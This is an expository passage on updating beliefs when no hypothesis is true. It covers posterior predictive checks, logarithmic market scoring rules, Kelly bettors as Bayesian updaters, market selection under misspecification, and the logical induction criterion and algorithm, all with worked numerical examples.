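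Mark Schervish rejects such tests in his textbook. He argues that if the class contains every distribution the agent is willing to consider, the agent can't reject the class without giving up probability models altogether. If the agent is willing to consider others, he says, it should add them and compute a new posterior. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every distribution that might be right. They point out that scientists often know something is wrong with a theory before they have a replacement, as physicists did with Newtonian physics at the start of the twentieth century.

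Other statisticians object that posterior predictive checks miss too many errors. Because the analyst fits and tests the model on the same data, some checks are almost impossible to fail. In the coin example, the posterior is centred on the observed share of heads, so the model would pass the first check on practically any sequence. An analyst who didn't think to count changes would have found nothing wrong. Model checking therefore requires a good guess about where the model might fail, even though the analyst doesn't have to think of the right hypothesis.

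The opposite problem arises with large samples, where a false model will fail some check even if its errors are harmless. Gelman and Shalizi accept this and look for errors that would affect the conclusions they care about. When they find one, they usually prefer to build a larger model that includes the old one as a special case. For example, some political scientists think people vote for the party closest to their own views, while others think voters prefer a party that leans the same way as they do but more strongly. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which both preferences influence votes.

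An open-minded agent could also use a check to decide when to accept new hypotheses. If the check is too lenient, the agent keeps poor hypotheses, and if it is too strict, the agent keeps adding false ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open how such a check would affect convergence.

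## Prediction markets as a way to weigh hypotheses

Hypotheses can gain or lose influence by betting against each other, which takes literally the comparison between a new hypothesis and a late-arriving trader. In a *prediction market*, people trade tickets that pay a dollar if some event happens, and the price of a ticket serves as a forecast of the event's probability. Whether the event happens determines who wins, so no trader needs to have a true hypothesis. But if every hypothesis bets in the standard way, the market reproduces Bayes' rule exactly, so any improvement on it has to come from a different way of betting.

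### Paying for honest forecasts

An organiser who wants an honest forecast can pay for it according to a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule pays a + b ln r, where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and a and b are amounts of money. Suppose b is $100, and the forecaster thinks that a candidate has an 80 per cent chance of winning an election. Apart from the fixed fee a, stating a probability of r brings an expected payment of

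100 × [0.8 ln r + 0.2 ln(1 − r)]

The forecaster's expected payoff is highest at r = 0.8. Stating 0.9 instead would lower it by $4.44, which is 100 times the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, joins a scoring rule and a betting market in a *market scoring rule*. A scoring rule alone doesn't combine the opinions of several people, and paying each of them separately is expensive. An ordinary betting market combines opinions, but nobody can bet unless someone else takes the other side. A market scoring rule always displays a current forecast, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p), where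 b is a positive constant. This is a loss if p′ is lower than p.

Each trader pays the previous trader's score, so the organiser pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people trade. If the market starts with equal probabilities for n outcomes, the organiser can lose at most b ln n.

### One trade

The same market can also sell tickets, as Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, explain. A program called a market maker offers a ticket on each outcome. If traders hold qᵢ tickets on outcome i, the program calculates

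C(q) = b ln Σ e^(qᵢ/b)

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase increases C. The price of a very small number of tickets on outcome i is

e^(qᵢ/b) / Σ e^(qⱼ/b)

These prices always sum to 1. Suppose the market concerns the election, b is $100 and nobody has bought anything yet, so each price is 50 cents. A trader who believes that the candidate has an 80 per cent chance buys tickets until the price reaches 80 cents:

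- **Tickets bought:** 138.63, because e^(1.3863) is 4 and 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8.
- **Cost:** 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = $91.63.
- **Profit if the candidate wins:** $138.63 − $91.63 = $47.00, which is also 100 ln(0.8/0.5).
- **Loss if the candidate loses:** $91.63, which is the size of 100 ln(0.2/0.5).

The trader expects to gain $19.27. Stopping at 70 cents would reduce this to $16.70, and going on to 90 cents would reduce it to $14.83. If a second trader then moves the price down to 60 cents, the organiser loses $18.23 overall if the candidate wins and gains $22.31 otherwise. The organiser can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.31, over any series of trades.

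The amount b also controls how easily the price moves. Buying ten tickets at 50 cents raises the price to 52.5 cents if b is $100, but to 73 cents if b is $10. A larger b keeps the price steadier but exposes the organiser to a larger loss.

Buying r tickets on an event multiplies its odds by e^(r/b) and leaves all probabilities conditional on the event unchanged. This is Jeffrey conditioning in the form that Pearl preferred. If a market on two coin flips starts from the coin agent's beliefs, a trader who raises the price of heads on the first flip from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the other prices just as the glimpse in poor light changed the agent's forecasts. Hanson proves that a bet on rain on Tuesday, given rain on Monday, does not change the forecast for Monday. With three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property.

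### Prices as weights on forecasters

Chen and Vaughan show that a market maker whose possible loss is limited, and whose prices don't change too abruptly, also provides a rule for weighing forecasters. In each round of their problem, each of n forecasters has a loss between 0 and 1. An algorithm assigns weights to the forecasters, and its loss is the weighted average of theirs.

We can turn the market into such an algorithm by treating each forecaster as an outcome and each loss as a sale of tickets. A forecaster with total loss L has had εL tickets sold, where ε is a small number. The resulting prices are the weights. With the logarithmic market, each weight is proportional to e^(−εL/b), so the weights form a Gibbs posterior with equal priors and learning rate ε/b.

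The limit on the market maker's loss then becomes a limit on regret. The market maker can owe at most b ln n more on the most successful outcome than it has collected. In the learning problem, the amount owed corresponds to the best forecaster's total loss and the amount collected to the algorithm's, with a small error because prices move during each trade. With the best choice of ε, the regret after T rounds is at most 2√(T ln n). For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this is 96, or less than 0.1 per round, whatever the sequence of losses. The Bayesian bound for ten equally weighted hypotheses is only 2.3 and doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it applies only to log loss.

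Chen and Vaughan extend the result to other markets. Choosing a convex cost function amounts to choosing a penalty that stops the weights from changing too quickly. For the logarithmic market, this penalty is equivalent to the KL divergence from equal weights, which also appeared in the optimisation problem that Bayes' rule solves. The correspondence concerns only the formula that turns trades into prices, so it doesn't show that real traders have useful information.

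### Wealth as posterior probability

The link with Bayes' rule is even closer when each hypothesis is a trader that uses *Kelly betting*, which means staking wealth so as to maximise its expected logarithm. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied such a market. It has no subsidised market maker, and an auctioneer sets the price at which the bets balance. If a ticket on heads costs m, a trader who gives heads a probability p above m stakes this fraction of their wealth on heads:

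(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, the trader stakes (m − p)/m on tails. When total wealth is 1, the bets balance if m equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. After a head, a trader with wealth w has

w × p / m

This is Bayes' rule, with wealth as the prior, p as the likelihood and the price m as the probability of the data.

Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one is certain that a coin's bias is 1/3 while the other is certain that it is 2/3. The price of heads is 1/2, and each trader stakes a third of their money, or $16.67. If the coin lands heads, the 2/3 trader has $66.67 and the other has $33.33, so the next price is 5/9. The price always equals the coin agent's forecast, and the ratio of the traders' wealth equals the agent's odds, so the ratio swings just as widely as those odds when the coin is fair.

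The bound on log loss also applies to the market. After any sequence of bets, a trader who started with a share w of the wealth has a share of w × e^(L − Lᵢ), where L is the market's total log loss and Lᵢ is the trader's. No share can exceed 1, so L is at most Lᵢ + ln(1/w).

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors, each with a different fixed belief about a coin's bias. The price closely followed the observed share of heads. In one run with ten heads in 15 flips, the distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over all biases. This market would therefore fail on Jeffrey's coin, with its ever longer runs, as that Bayesian did. A market can escape the limits of Bayesian updating only if its traders bet differently or have richer strategies, as in logical induction, which uses a market in logical sentences.

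### Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount

Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, either because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing too much or because they don't fully trust their own probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that they bet exactly like full Kelly bettors with a belief of

λp + (1 − λ)m

This belief differs from the price by λ(p − m), so the Kelly formula gives λ times the original stake. In effect, these traders average their own belief with the price.

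If everyone uses the same λ, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. After each flip, a trader's wealth is 1 − λ times their old wealth plus λ times what they would have had under full Kelly betting. In the example with two traders, a head raises the wealth share of the trader who gives heads a probability of 2/3 from 0.5 to 0.667 under full Kelly betting. With λ = 0.1, the new share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.667, or about 0.517.

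| | Full Kelly | One tenth of Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 2/3 trader after one head | 0.667 | 0.517 |
| Next price of heads | 0.556 | 0.506 |
| Effect of a head on a nearly ruined 1/3 trader | wealth falls by 50% | wealth falls by 5% |
| Effect of a tail on the same trader | wealth rises by 100% | wealth rises by 10% |
| Expected extra log loss of the price over 1,000 fair flips | about 51 | about 3 |

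The third and fourth rows explain the last one. Under full Kelly betting, a head and a tail cancel out, so a nearly ruined trader has no tendency to recover. At one tenth of Kelly, a head and a tail together multiply the trader's wealth by 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.045. The trader therefore recovers, and the wealth keeps moving back towards an equal split, where the price is right. A tempered posterior doesn't recover this way, because a head and a tail still cancel out.

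Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, studied this update as a forecasting algorithm and described it as "slowing down Bayes". An agent that uses it can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis. In the proof, π(h) is again the prior of a hypothesis h, x is the whole data sequence and M(x) is the probability that the agent's successive forecasts gave to x.

1. Replace each hypothesis h with a cautious version, whose forecast is λ times that of h plus 1 − λ times the agent's own. The slowed update is ordinary Bayesian updating on these cautious versions. By the usual bound, ln M(x) is therefore at least ln π(h) plus the log probability that the cautious version of h gave to x.
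2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The cautious version's log probability is therefore at least λ ln P(x | h) + (1 − λ) ln M(x).
3. Combining the two gives −ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x | h) − (1/λ) ln π(h).

For the coin agent at λ = 0.1, the total regret is at most 6.9 instead of 0.69, however many times the coin is flipped. Fixed share with a constant switching rate, by contrast, loses a little on every flip if one hypothesis is true.

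In return, if the agent adjusts λ to the number of observations T, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed mixture of N hypotheses by at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N. The excess per observation therefore tends to zero as T grows, as it does with stacking under suitable conditions. Ordinary updating has no such guarantee. Under the slowed update, a hypothesis that gives zero probability to what happens loses only a fraction λ of its weight, rather than all of it as under ordinary or tempered updating.

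The drawback of this flexibility is that forecasts may never settle. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues with λ = 0.2, the market price kept fluctuating while the observed share of heads converged. The price behaved roughly like an average that gives each flip 4 per cent less weight than the one after it.

They also suggest that traders could choose λ by treating their own belief and the market price as two forecasters and shifting weight towards whichever does better. A trader who starts with equal weights can never lose more than half their wealth this way. Giving the price a lot of weight is often wise. In one online sports-forecasting contest, the simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

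### Which traders survive

Economists have long suspected that markets weed out people with irrational beliefs. In *Under-reaction*, Massari (2025) credits Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) with confirming this for Bayesians whose hypotheses include the truth. In their model, traders receive an income in every period and can buy a claim on consumption in every possible future. Each trader values later consumption less than earlier consumption and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

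The traders don't have to be Kelly bettors, but the logarithmic case is the easiest to follow. If two equally patient traders, A and B, have logarithmic utility, then after any history

consumption of A / consumption of B = constant × (probability A gave to the history) / (probability B gave to it)

If B has a higher log loss per period in the long run, B's share of consumption shrinks to zero. The same holds for other utility functions if going without consumption is painful enough and total income stays between two fixed limits. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one learns it, and so drives out anyone whose forecasts remain different.

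Massari asks what happens if no hypothesis is true. In the model, a Bayesian trades with someone who under-reacts to evidence by using the slowed update with a fixed λ below 1. The traders have the same patience and information and start with the same finite set of hypotheses, each of which treats the observations as independent. Every forecast probability stays above some positive minimum.

Massari's first theorem is that the under-reacting trader always keeps some minimum share of consumption. This follows from the bound on the slowed update, because a Bayesian's total log loss is never lower than that of the best hypothesis in the class. With two equally likely hypotheses and λ = 0.2, the under-reacting trader's total log loss exceeds the Bayesian's by at most 5 ln 2. If both have logarithmic utility and start with equal consumption, the under-reacting trader therefore never consumes less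 than 1/32 as much as the Bayesian.

Another theorem shows that the Bayesian's share shrinks to zero with probability 1 if some mixture of the hypotheses fits the long-run frequencies better than any single hypothesis does and λ is below a threshold. In Massari's example, the real probability of an event is 0.5, the hypotheses put it at 0.4 and 0.7, and the Bayesian settles on 0.4.

Suppose the under-reacting trader, with λ = 0.2, were also nearly certain of 0.4. The cautious version of the 0.7 hypothesis would then be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. This is closer to the truth than 0.4, so the 0.7 hypothesis would regain weight. The under-reacting trader therefore never settles on 0.4 and keeps mixing the two hypotheses, which makes their forecasts more accurate on average than the Bayesian's.

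The threshold for λ in this example is 2/3. For the coin agent's hypotheses, any λ below 1 is small enough if the coin is fair, but λ must be below about 0.41 if the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If λ is above the threshold, the under-reacting trader may settle on the same hypothesis as the Bayesian, and both then survive.

A Bayesian could reply by considering every bias between 0 and 1. With a fair coin, this would eventually work. After 10,000 flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have an expected extra log loss of about 4, compared with about 28 for the under-reacting trader who has only two hypotheses and uses λ = 0.1. But if the coin's real bias were 1/3, the under-reacting trader's extra loss would never exceed about 7, while the Bayesian's would grow without limit, though only logarithmically. Massari also points out that some classes of hypotheses have no natural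 way to include every mixture, for example when the hypotheses are very different kinds of forecasting program.

### No general ranking

Under-reaction does not always win against other kinds of trader. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, compared four ways of learning:

- ordinary Bayesian updating;
- under-reaction, keeping 65 per cent of the old weights after each observation;
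- a moving average of the under-reacting trader's recent forecasts;
- Bayesian updating with a memory of one observation, which starts again from the prior each time.

All four traders considered two hypotheses. State 1 has probability 0.3 under one and 0.8 under the other, and both assume that states are independent across periods. In some simulations, the real states were independent, but state 1 had a different probability. In others, the real states followed a Markov chain, in which the probability of each state depends on the previous one.

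| Real probability of state 1 | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 0.60 in every period | Moving average |
| 0.25 in every period | Bayes, under-reaction and moving average |
| 0.15 after state 1, 0.75 after state 2 | Moving average |
| 0.75 after state 1, 0.15 after state 2 | One-observation memory |
| 0.35 after state 1, 0.20 after state 2 | Bayes, under-reaction and moving average |

When the real probability is 0.60, mixing the two hypotheses helps, and a moving average helps further by smoothing the mixture's fluctuations. When the real probability is 0.25, no mixture beats the 0.3 hypothesis, so the three traders who settle on that hypothesis do equally well.

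In the fourth row, states tend to repeat. The trader with almost no memory forecasts state 1 with probability 0.66 after state 1 and 0.41 after state 2. These forecasts are rough, but they change in the right direction. Their average divergence from the truth is about 0.11 per period, compared with 0.20 for the 0.3 hypothesis, on which the Bayesian settles. Smoothing is a disadvantage here because the other traders can't adapt quickly when the state changes. The trader with almost no memory owns nearly everything within 100 periods.

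These results are consistent with Massari's first theorem, since under-reaction never does worse in the long run than ordinary updating on the same hypotheses. But neither rule is safe against all competitors. Bottazzi and colleagues prove that a Bayesian trader who treats the other traders' forecasts as the hypotheses survives whatever the real process is. The strategy requires knowing how everyone else forecasts, and it ensures only that the trader keeps up with the best of the others, who may all be wrong.

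### From idealised markets to real ones

Real prediction markets have a good record. The Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet on American presidential elections, and in a comparison Hanson cites, they were closer to the result than major opinion polls 451 times out of 591. Small markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. The theorems about survival describe what happens after a very long series of bets, so they don't explain these successes.

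*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin, 2024) proves a theorem with weaker assumptions about how people trade. The market divides all the money staked among those who backed the right outcome, in proportion to their bets. If at least one trader forecasts the probabilities correctly and always stakes more than some fixed share of their wealth, the market's forecast converges on the correct probabilities, whatever the others do. The organiser doesn't need to know which trader is right, but the theorem requires that one is, so it doesn't show that a market can be more accurate than all of its traders.

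Wealth also depends on things other than accuracy. In the model Massari uses, a more patient trader saves more. Suppose the Bayesian who settles on 0.4 values consumption in the next period at 99 per cent of consumption now, while the under-reacting trader values it at 96 per cent. Each period, the Bayesian loses about 2 per cent of relative wealth through worse forecasts but gains about 3 per cent through greater patience. The under-reacting trader's share of wealth therefore shrinks towards zero despite better forecasts. Bottazzi and colleagues add that attitudes to risk can decide who survives if total income grows without limit, and that incomplete markets or limits on borrowing may change the results.

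The largest prediction markets today, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, match offers from buyers and sellers instead of using Hanson's rule, so traders face fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and a limited supply of tickets at each price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three possible outcomes to show that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money even without these costs.

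| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster's probability | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The forecaster has a smaller squared error than the market, but Kelly betting on the forecaster's probabilities loses 28 cents per dollar on average. This is consistent with the theory of Kelly betting, which measures accuracy by log loss. The forecaster's expected log loss is 2.73, compared with 2.09 for the market, because the forecaster gave the most likely outcome a probability of only 0.04. With fixed prices and no fees, a Kelly bettor whose expected log loss is lower than the market's makes money on average.

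Gu and colleagues prove that each proper scoring rule has its own betting strategy, which makes money on average whenever the forecaster scores better than the market under that rule and the bets don't move prices too much. For squared error, the forecaster buys tickets in proportion to their probability minus the price, and sells when the difference is negative. In the example, this strategy would turn the expected loss into a gain.

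The difficulty also arises in practice. Gu and colleagues report that every AI system on a leaderboard that converts forecasts into trades lost money, though several forecast better than the market. They tested their own method with real money on Kalshi, where one of them works. It made a profit over a month despite fees and limited supply. This is encouraging, but a month is too short to show who would survive in the long run.

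## Logical induction

Someone who knows how to calculate π may still have no idea whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is a 7. A probability of 10 per cent seems sensible, but the axioms of probability rule it out for anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. The probability must therefore be 1 if the digit is a 7 and, by the same reasoning, 0 if it isn't. The mathematician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

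An agent in this position has *logical uncertainty*. It needs more calculation, but Bayes' rule only describes how to respond to observations. Nine of the ten hypotheses about the digit contradict arithmetic, but the agent can't work out which nine. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which programs cooperate only if they can prove something about each other. Such a program treats probably true and probably false statements the same if it has proved neither.

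In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a betting market. They require only that no fast betting program can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking a limited amount. They call a sequence of prices that meets this requirement a *logical inductor* and show that it has many of the properties one would want from sensible beliefs.

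### The market and its traders

The market runs in numbered rounds called days. A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The *market* sets a price each day for every sentence in a formal language. If the price of a sentence is 10 cents, anyone can buy or sell tickets on it for 10 cents each. A ticket is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

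A *trader* is a program that issues an order each day. The order specifies how many tickets to buy or sell on which sentences, and it can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. Traders face two restrictions:

- **Speed.** The time a trader takes to write its order for day n can't grow faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in prices can't cause a sudden jump in the number of tickets that a trader orders.

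The second restriction prevents a paradox. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", and a trader that buys a ticket if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. No price is safe for the market, because below 50 cents the sentence is true and the trader profits from buying, while at 50 cents or more it is false and the trader profits from selling. A trader whose trades vary continuously with the price, buying at low prices and selling at high ones, must do nothing at some price in between, and the market can choose that price.

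### What counts as exploitation

Traders may hold tickets on sentences that nobody has proved or disproved yet, so exploitation is defined using the value of their tickets in every *plausible world*. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that follows the rules for words such as "and" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far.

A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible at the time, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

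Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the deductive process publishes a proof on day 10, the trader never risked more than the $4.50 it had spent by day 9. Every ticket is worth a dollar from day 10 on, so the trader's net worth is $5 that day and then rises by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also exploit the market without holding a ticket that ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B alone. If a ticket on A costs 20 cents and a ticket on B costs 30, the pair costs 50 cents. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the pair is worth at least a dollar in every plausible world.

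A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, given the deductive process. This is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it allows a trader to make a sure profit, as long as the profit is limited, and ignores traders that are too slow. The weakening is necessary because otherwise anyone who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't could make a Dutch book against the agent.

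### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm works like this:

1. **List the traders.** Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that hasn't produced a valid order within its limit trades nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list, and the k-th trader starts on day k.
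2. **Give each trader a budget.** For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, create a copy that scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world. A trader that would have stayed within the budget anyway trades as before.
3. **Combine them.** Add up all the copies' orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Together the weighted copies can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list exploits the market, the combined trader does too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
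4. **Set the prices.** Find prices for day n at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's order in any world.

The gains allowed by the last step add up to less than a dollar over all time. The combined trader therefore can't exploit the market, so no trader on the list can either.

The last step relies on a fixed-point argument. It uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy at the current prices and lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. The trader can't profit at those prices, because any ticket it buys costs a full dollar and any ticket it sells brings in nothing.

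For example, if there is one sentence and the trader orders 0.6 − p tickets at price p, the fixed point is 60 cents. If the trader orders a ticket at every price, the fixed point is a dollar.

The algorithm finds approximate fixed points by trying one list of prices after another. For each list, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences in that day's order, and 30 sentences have more than a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues give no general figure for the running time, because it depends on the sequence in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, but they call it "abysmal".

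### Beliefs that cannot swing forever

If a coin is fair, the coin agent's posterior keeps swinging between its hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3. To put this in logical terms, suppose flip n lands heads if a certain remote digit of π is even, and that these digits behave like flips of a fair coin. The coin agent's probability for the sentence "in the long run, more than half of the flips land heads" is its posterior for the 2/3 hypothesis.

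Demski's bookmaker profited from such swings by buying at 33 cents and selling at 67. A trader that does the same, holding at most one ticket at a time, exploits the market. It could lose 33 cents on its first ticket, but each purchase and sale earns it 34 cents. After one such cycle, it would still be 1 cent ahead even if the next ticket turned out to be worthless. Its net loss can therefore never exceed 33 cents, while its profit grows without limit as the cycles repeat.

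A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for any fixed sentence must converge. A trader exploits the market if its profit grows without limit at the prices the market actually sets, whereas a Dutch book requires a profit guaranteed in advance.

In the full proof, the trader has to buy gradually as the price falls towards 33 cents, since a sudden purchase would break the continuity rule. The trader also needs the limit of one ticket. If it bought 10 tickets, then 100, then 1,000, it could profit on every completed batch, but its possible losses would grow without bound, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

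The limiting prices also obey the axioms of probability, and the prices of provable sentences tend to 1. If A and B can't both be true but the price of "A or B" stayed below the sum of their prices, a trader could profit every day by buying the ticket for "A or B" and selling the tickets for A and B.

### Calibration

The coin agent is also badly calibrated, since only half of the flips where it favours heads land heads. A trader can sell a ticket on heads whenever the price is above 60 cents. It receives about 67 cents per ticket and pays out 50 cents on average, for a profit of about 17 cents. The trader needs only a record of how often the market's forecasts have come true, not a theory of the coin.

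Garrabrant and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. It applies when an efficient program can list a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and the deductive process eventually settles each of them. Suppose the price of the day's sentence lies between 78 and 82 cents on infinitely many days. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 78 and 82 per cent. The proof uses a trader that limits how many unsettled tickets it holds, so that delays in settling them can't bankrupt it.

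If the share doesn't converge, the theorem only ensures that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to that range. For example, sentences might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with one unpredictable digit of π per cluster deciding whether its sentences are all true or all false. The right price is 50 cents throughout, but after 1,111 sentences, the share of true ones is either at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent. If each answer becomes available before the next sentence arrives, the guarantee is stronger, and the average gap between price and truth always tends to zero.

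A logical inductor is calibrated because no trader could profit from its errors. Unlike the calibration in Dawid's theorem, this calibration doesn't depend on a prior that includes the truth.

This is compatible with Oakes's result that no forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. The sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents works like his snow example. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents. A test with a sharp cutoff at 50 cents would show that the sentences priced below it were all true and the rest all false. Traders can't apply that test, because their orders must change continuously with the price.

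### What other patterns the prices capture

Another theorem covers the digits of π. It concerns a series of sentences that an efficient program can write down and that are all provable or refutable, such as "this digit is a 7" for ever more remote digits. Suppose the share of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole series and in every infinite subseries that a trader could pick out using past prices and fast calculations. Then the price of the n-th sentence on day n also tends to p. If remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of a 7 tends to 10 cents, long before anyone could calculate the digit. In the fair-coin example, the price of heads tends to 50 cents, the forecast that the coin agent could not settle on.

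If every sentence in the series is provable, p is 1, and the market's prices for the sentences tend to a dollar, however long the individual proofs are. Each run of heads or tails on Jeffrey's coin is five times longer than the last, so an efficient program can predict every flip. As long as the deductive process eventually outputs the flips, the price of the correct outcome tends to a dollar, whereas the agent with a prior over all biases never learned the pattern.

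The published theorems assume that a computable theory settles the sentences, so they do not cover a truly random coin. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can build a logical inductor with a source of randomness, but do not give the details.

**Undecidable sentences.** If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, for example, a trader could buy one ticket when it fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, spending at most a dollar in total on unlimited tickets, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. The price may wrongly be 0 or 1 on any single day, but later prices can correct this, whereas an agent that follows Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

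Suppose the language includes symbols that the axioms don't mention, and these stand for a sequence of observed bits. The limiting price of any finite sequence is at least a fixed constant C times the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. This predictor, which no program can compute exactly, mixes all computable forecasters and gives simpler ones more weight. The total log loss of the limiting prices therefore exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most a constant. This result covers only the limiting prices, which take unlimited computing time to reach, and C may be tiny.

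**Trust in later beliefs.** If the axioms can describe computer programs, the market can also set prices for sentences about its own future prices. Today's price for a sentence then tends to equal today's expected value of its later price, which is one of the requirements of radical probabilism. Today's probability for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is also at least about 95 per cent.

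This theorem needs a condition that phases in gradually rather than at an exact price, for the same reason as calibration does. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents next year". If next year's price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the market should not defer to that price. The theorem applies only to prices that the same algorithm will compute later, so it doesn't require anyone to trust beliefs that a drug will cause.

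### Betting on part of the world

A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every possible sequence of observations, but a trader can ignore everything except a few sentences. For example, if the price of a sentence differs from the price of its double negation, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. This corrects the prices even if the trader has no information about what the sentence means.

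Suppose that a coin always lands heads on even-numbered flips and is unpredictable on odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses. One gives a 99 per cent chance to heads on even flips and to tails on odd flips, and the other gives heads a 50 per cent chance on every flip. The first is almost perfect on even flips but so overconfident on odd flips that its average log loss is 2.32 per pair of flips, compared with 1.39 for the second. The Bayesian therefore settles on the second hypothesis and forecasts 50 per cent even for the flips that always land heads. In a logical inductor, a trader can use the first hypothesis's accurate forecasts by betting only on even flips.

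The Bayesian could add a hypothesis that combines the best parts of both. But it would then need a separate complete hypothesis for each combination of partial patterns, while each trader can contribute a pattern separately.

Traders also update differently from hypotheses. A trader might value a ticket on "this digit is a 7" at 10 cents today, calculate overnight that the digit is even, and value the ticket at nothing tomorrow, without having made any new observation to condition on. The market doesn't condition either, because it sets each day's prices by a new search for a fixed point.

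One can compute conditional probabilities in this market by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. Doing this for every A gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. This works even though the prices on a particular day may be inconsistent, for example because "A and B" is still priced higher than B.

### The Bayesian Tyrant

Demski argues in the parable *The Bayesian Tyrant* that one can use Bayes' rule to shift weight between hypotheses without requiring each hypothesis to follow it. In the parable, a king sets up a betting market to advise him. One trader, the Fool, knows nothing about the kingdom but gets rich by recording the market's errors and betting accordingly. His records show, for example, that events with a market probability of 90 per cent happen only 85 per cent of the time.

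The king dislikes this and decrees that everyone must register a prior in advance, update it by Bayes' rule and place Kelly bets. Most traders leave, because writing down every kind of evidence that might affect them is too much work. The Fool stays and registers a prior about some numbers posted on a tree. The numbers are odds compiled by the gamblers who left, and the Fool uses them to outbid the honest Bayesians. The gamblers eventually overthrow the king.

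In Demski's story, the exiled king's cousin tells him that Kelly betting alone would have done no harm. In a market of Kelly bettors, wealth moves between traders by Bayes' rule, however the traders arrive at their probabilities. If updating by Bayes' rule were the best way to form those probabilities, traders who did so would end up with the money, and the king wouldn't need a law to require it. Demski sees no reason to expect this, because traders can also improve their probabilities by thinking longer.

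The argument is weaker when traders bet only on the next observation. If a trader's forecast is a fixed function of the past, multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for every sequence. The trader forecasts exactly as a Bayesian who started with that distribution would, so the usual bound on log loss applies even if the trader never explicitly adopted a prior. The difference between traders and Bayesians matters when traders also bet on distant events or unproved statements, because their prices for the same ticket can then change through reasoning alone, without new observations.

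Demski's proposal is only a step towards logical induction. It still requires each hypothesis to have consistent probabilities for everything at any given time, while a trader in a logical inductor can bet on just one pair of sentences.

### What the guarantees leave out

The criterion doesn't restrict prices over any finite period. One could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with random numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore give no basis for deciding how far to trust today's prices.

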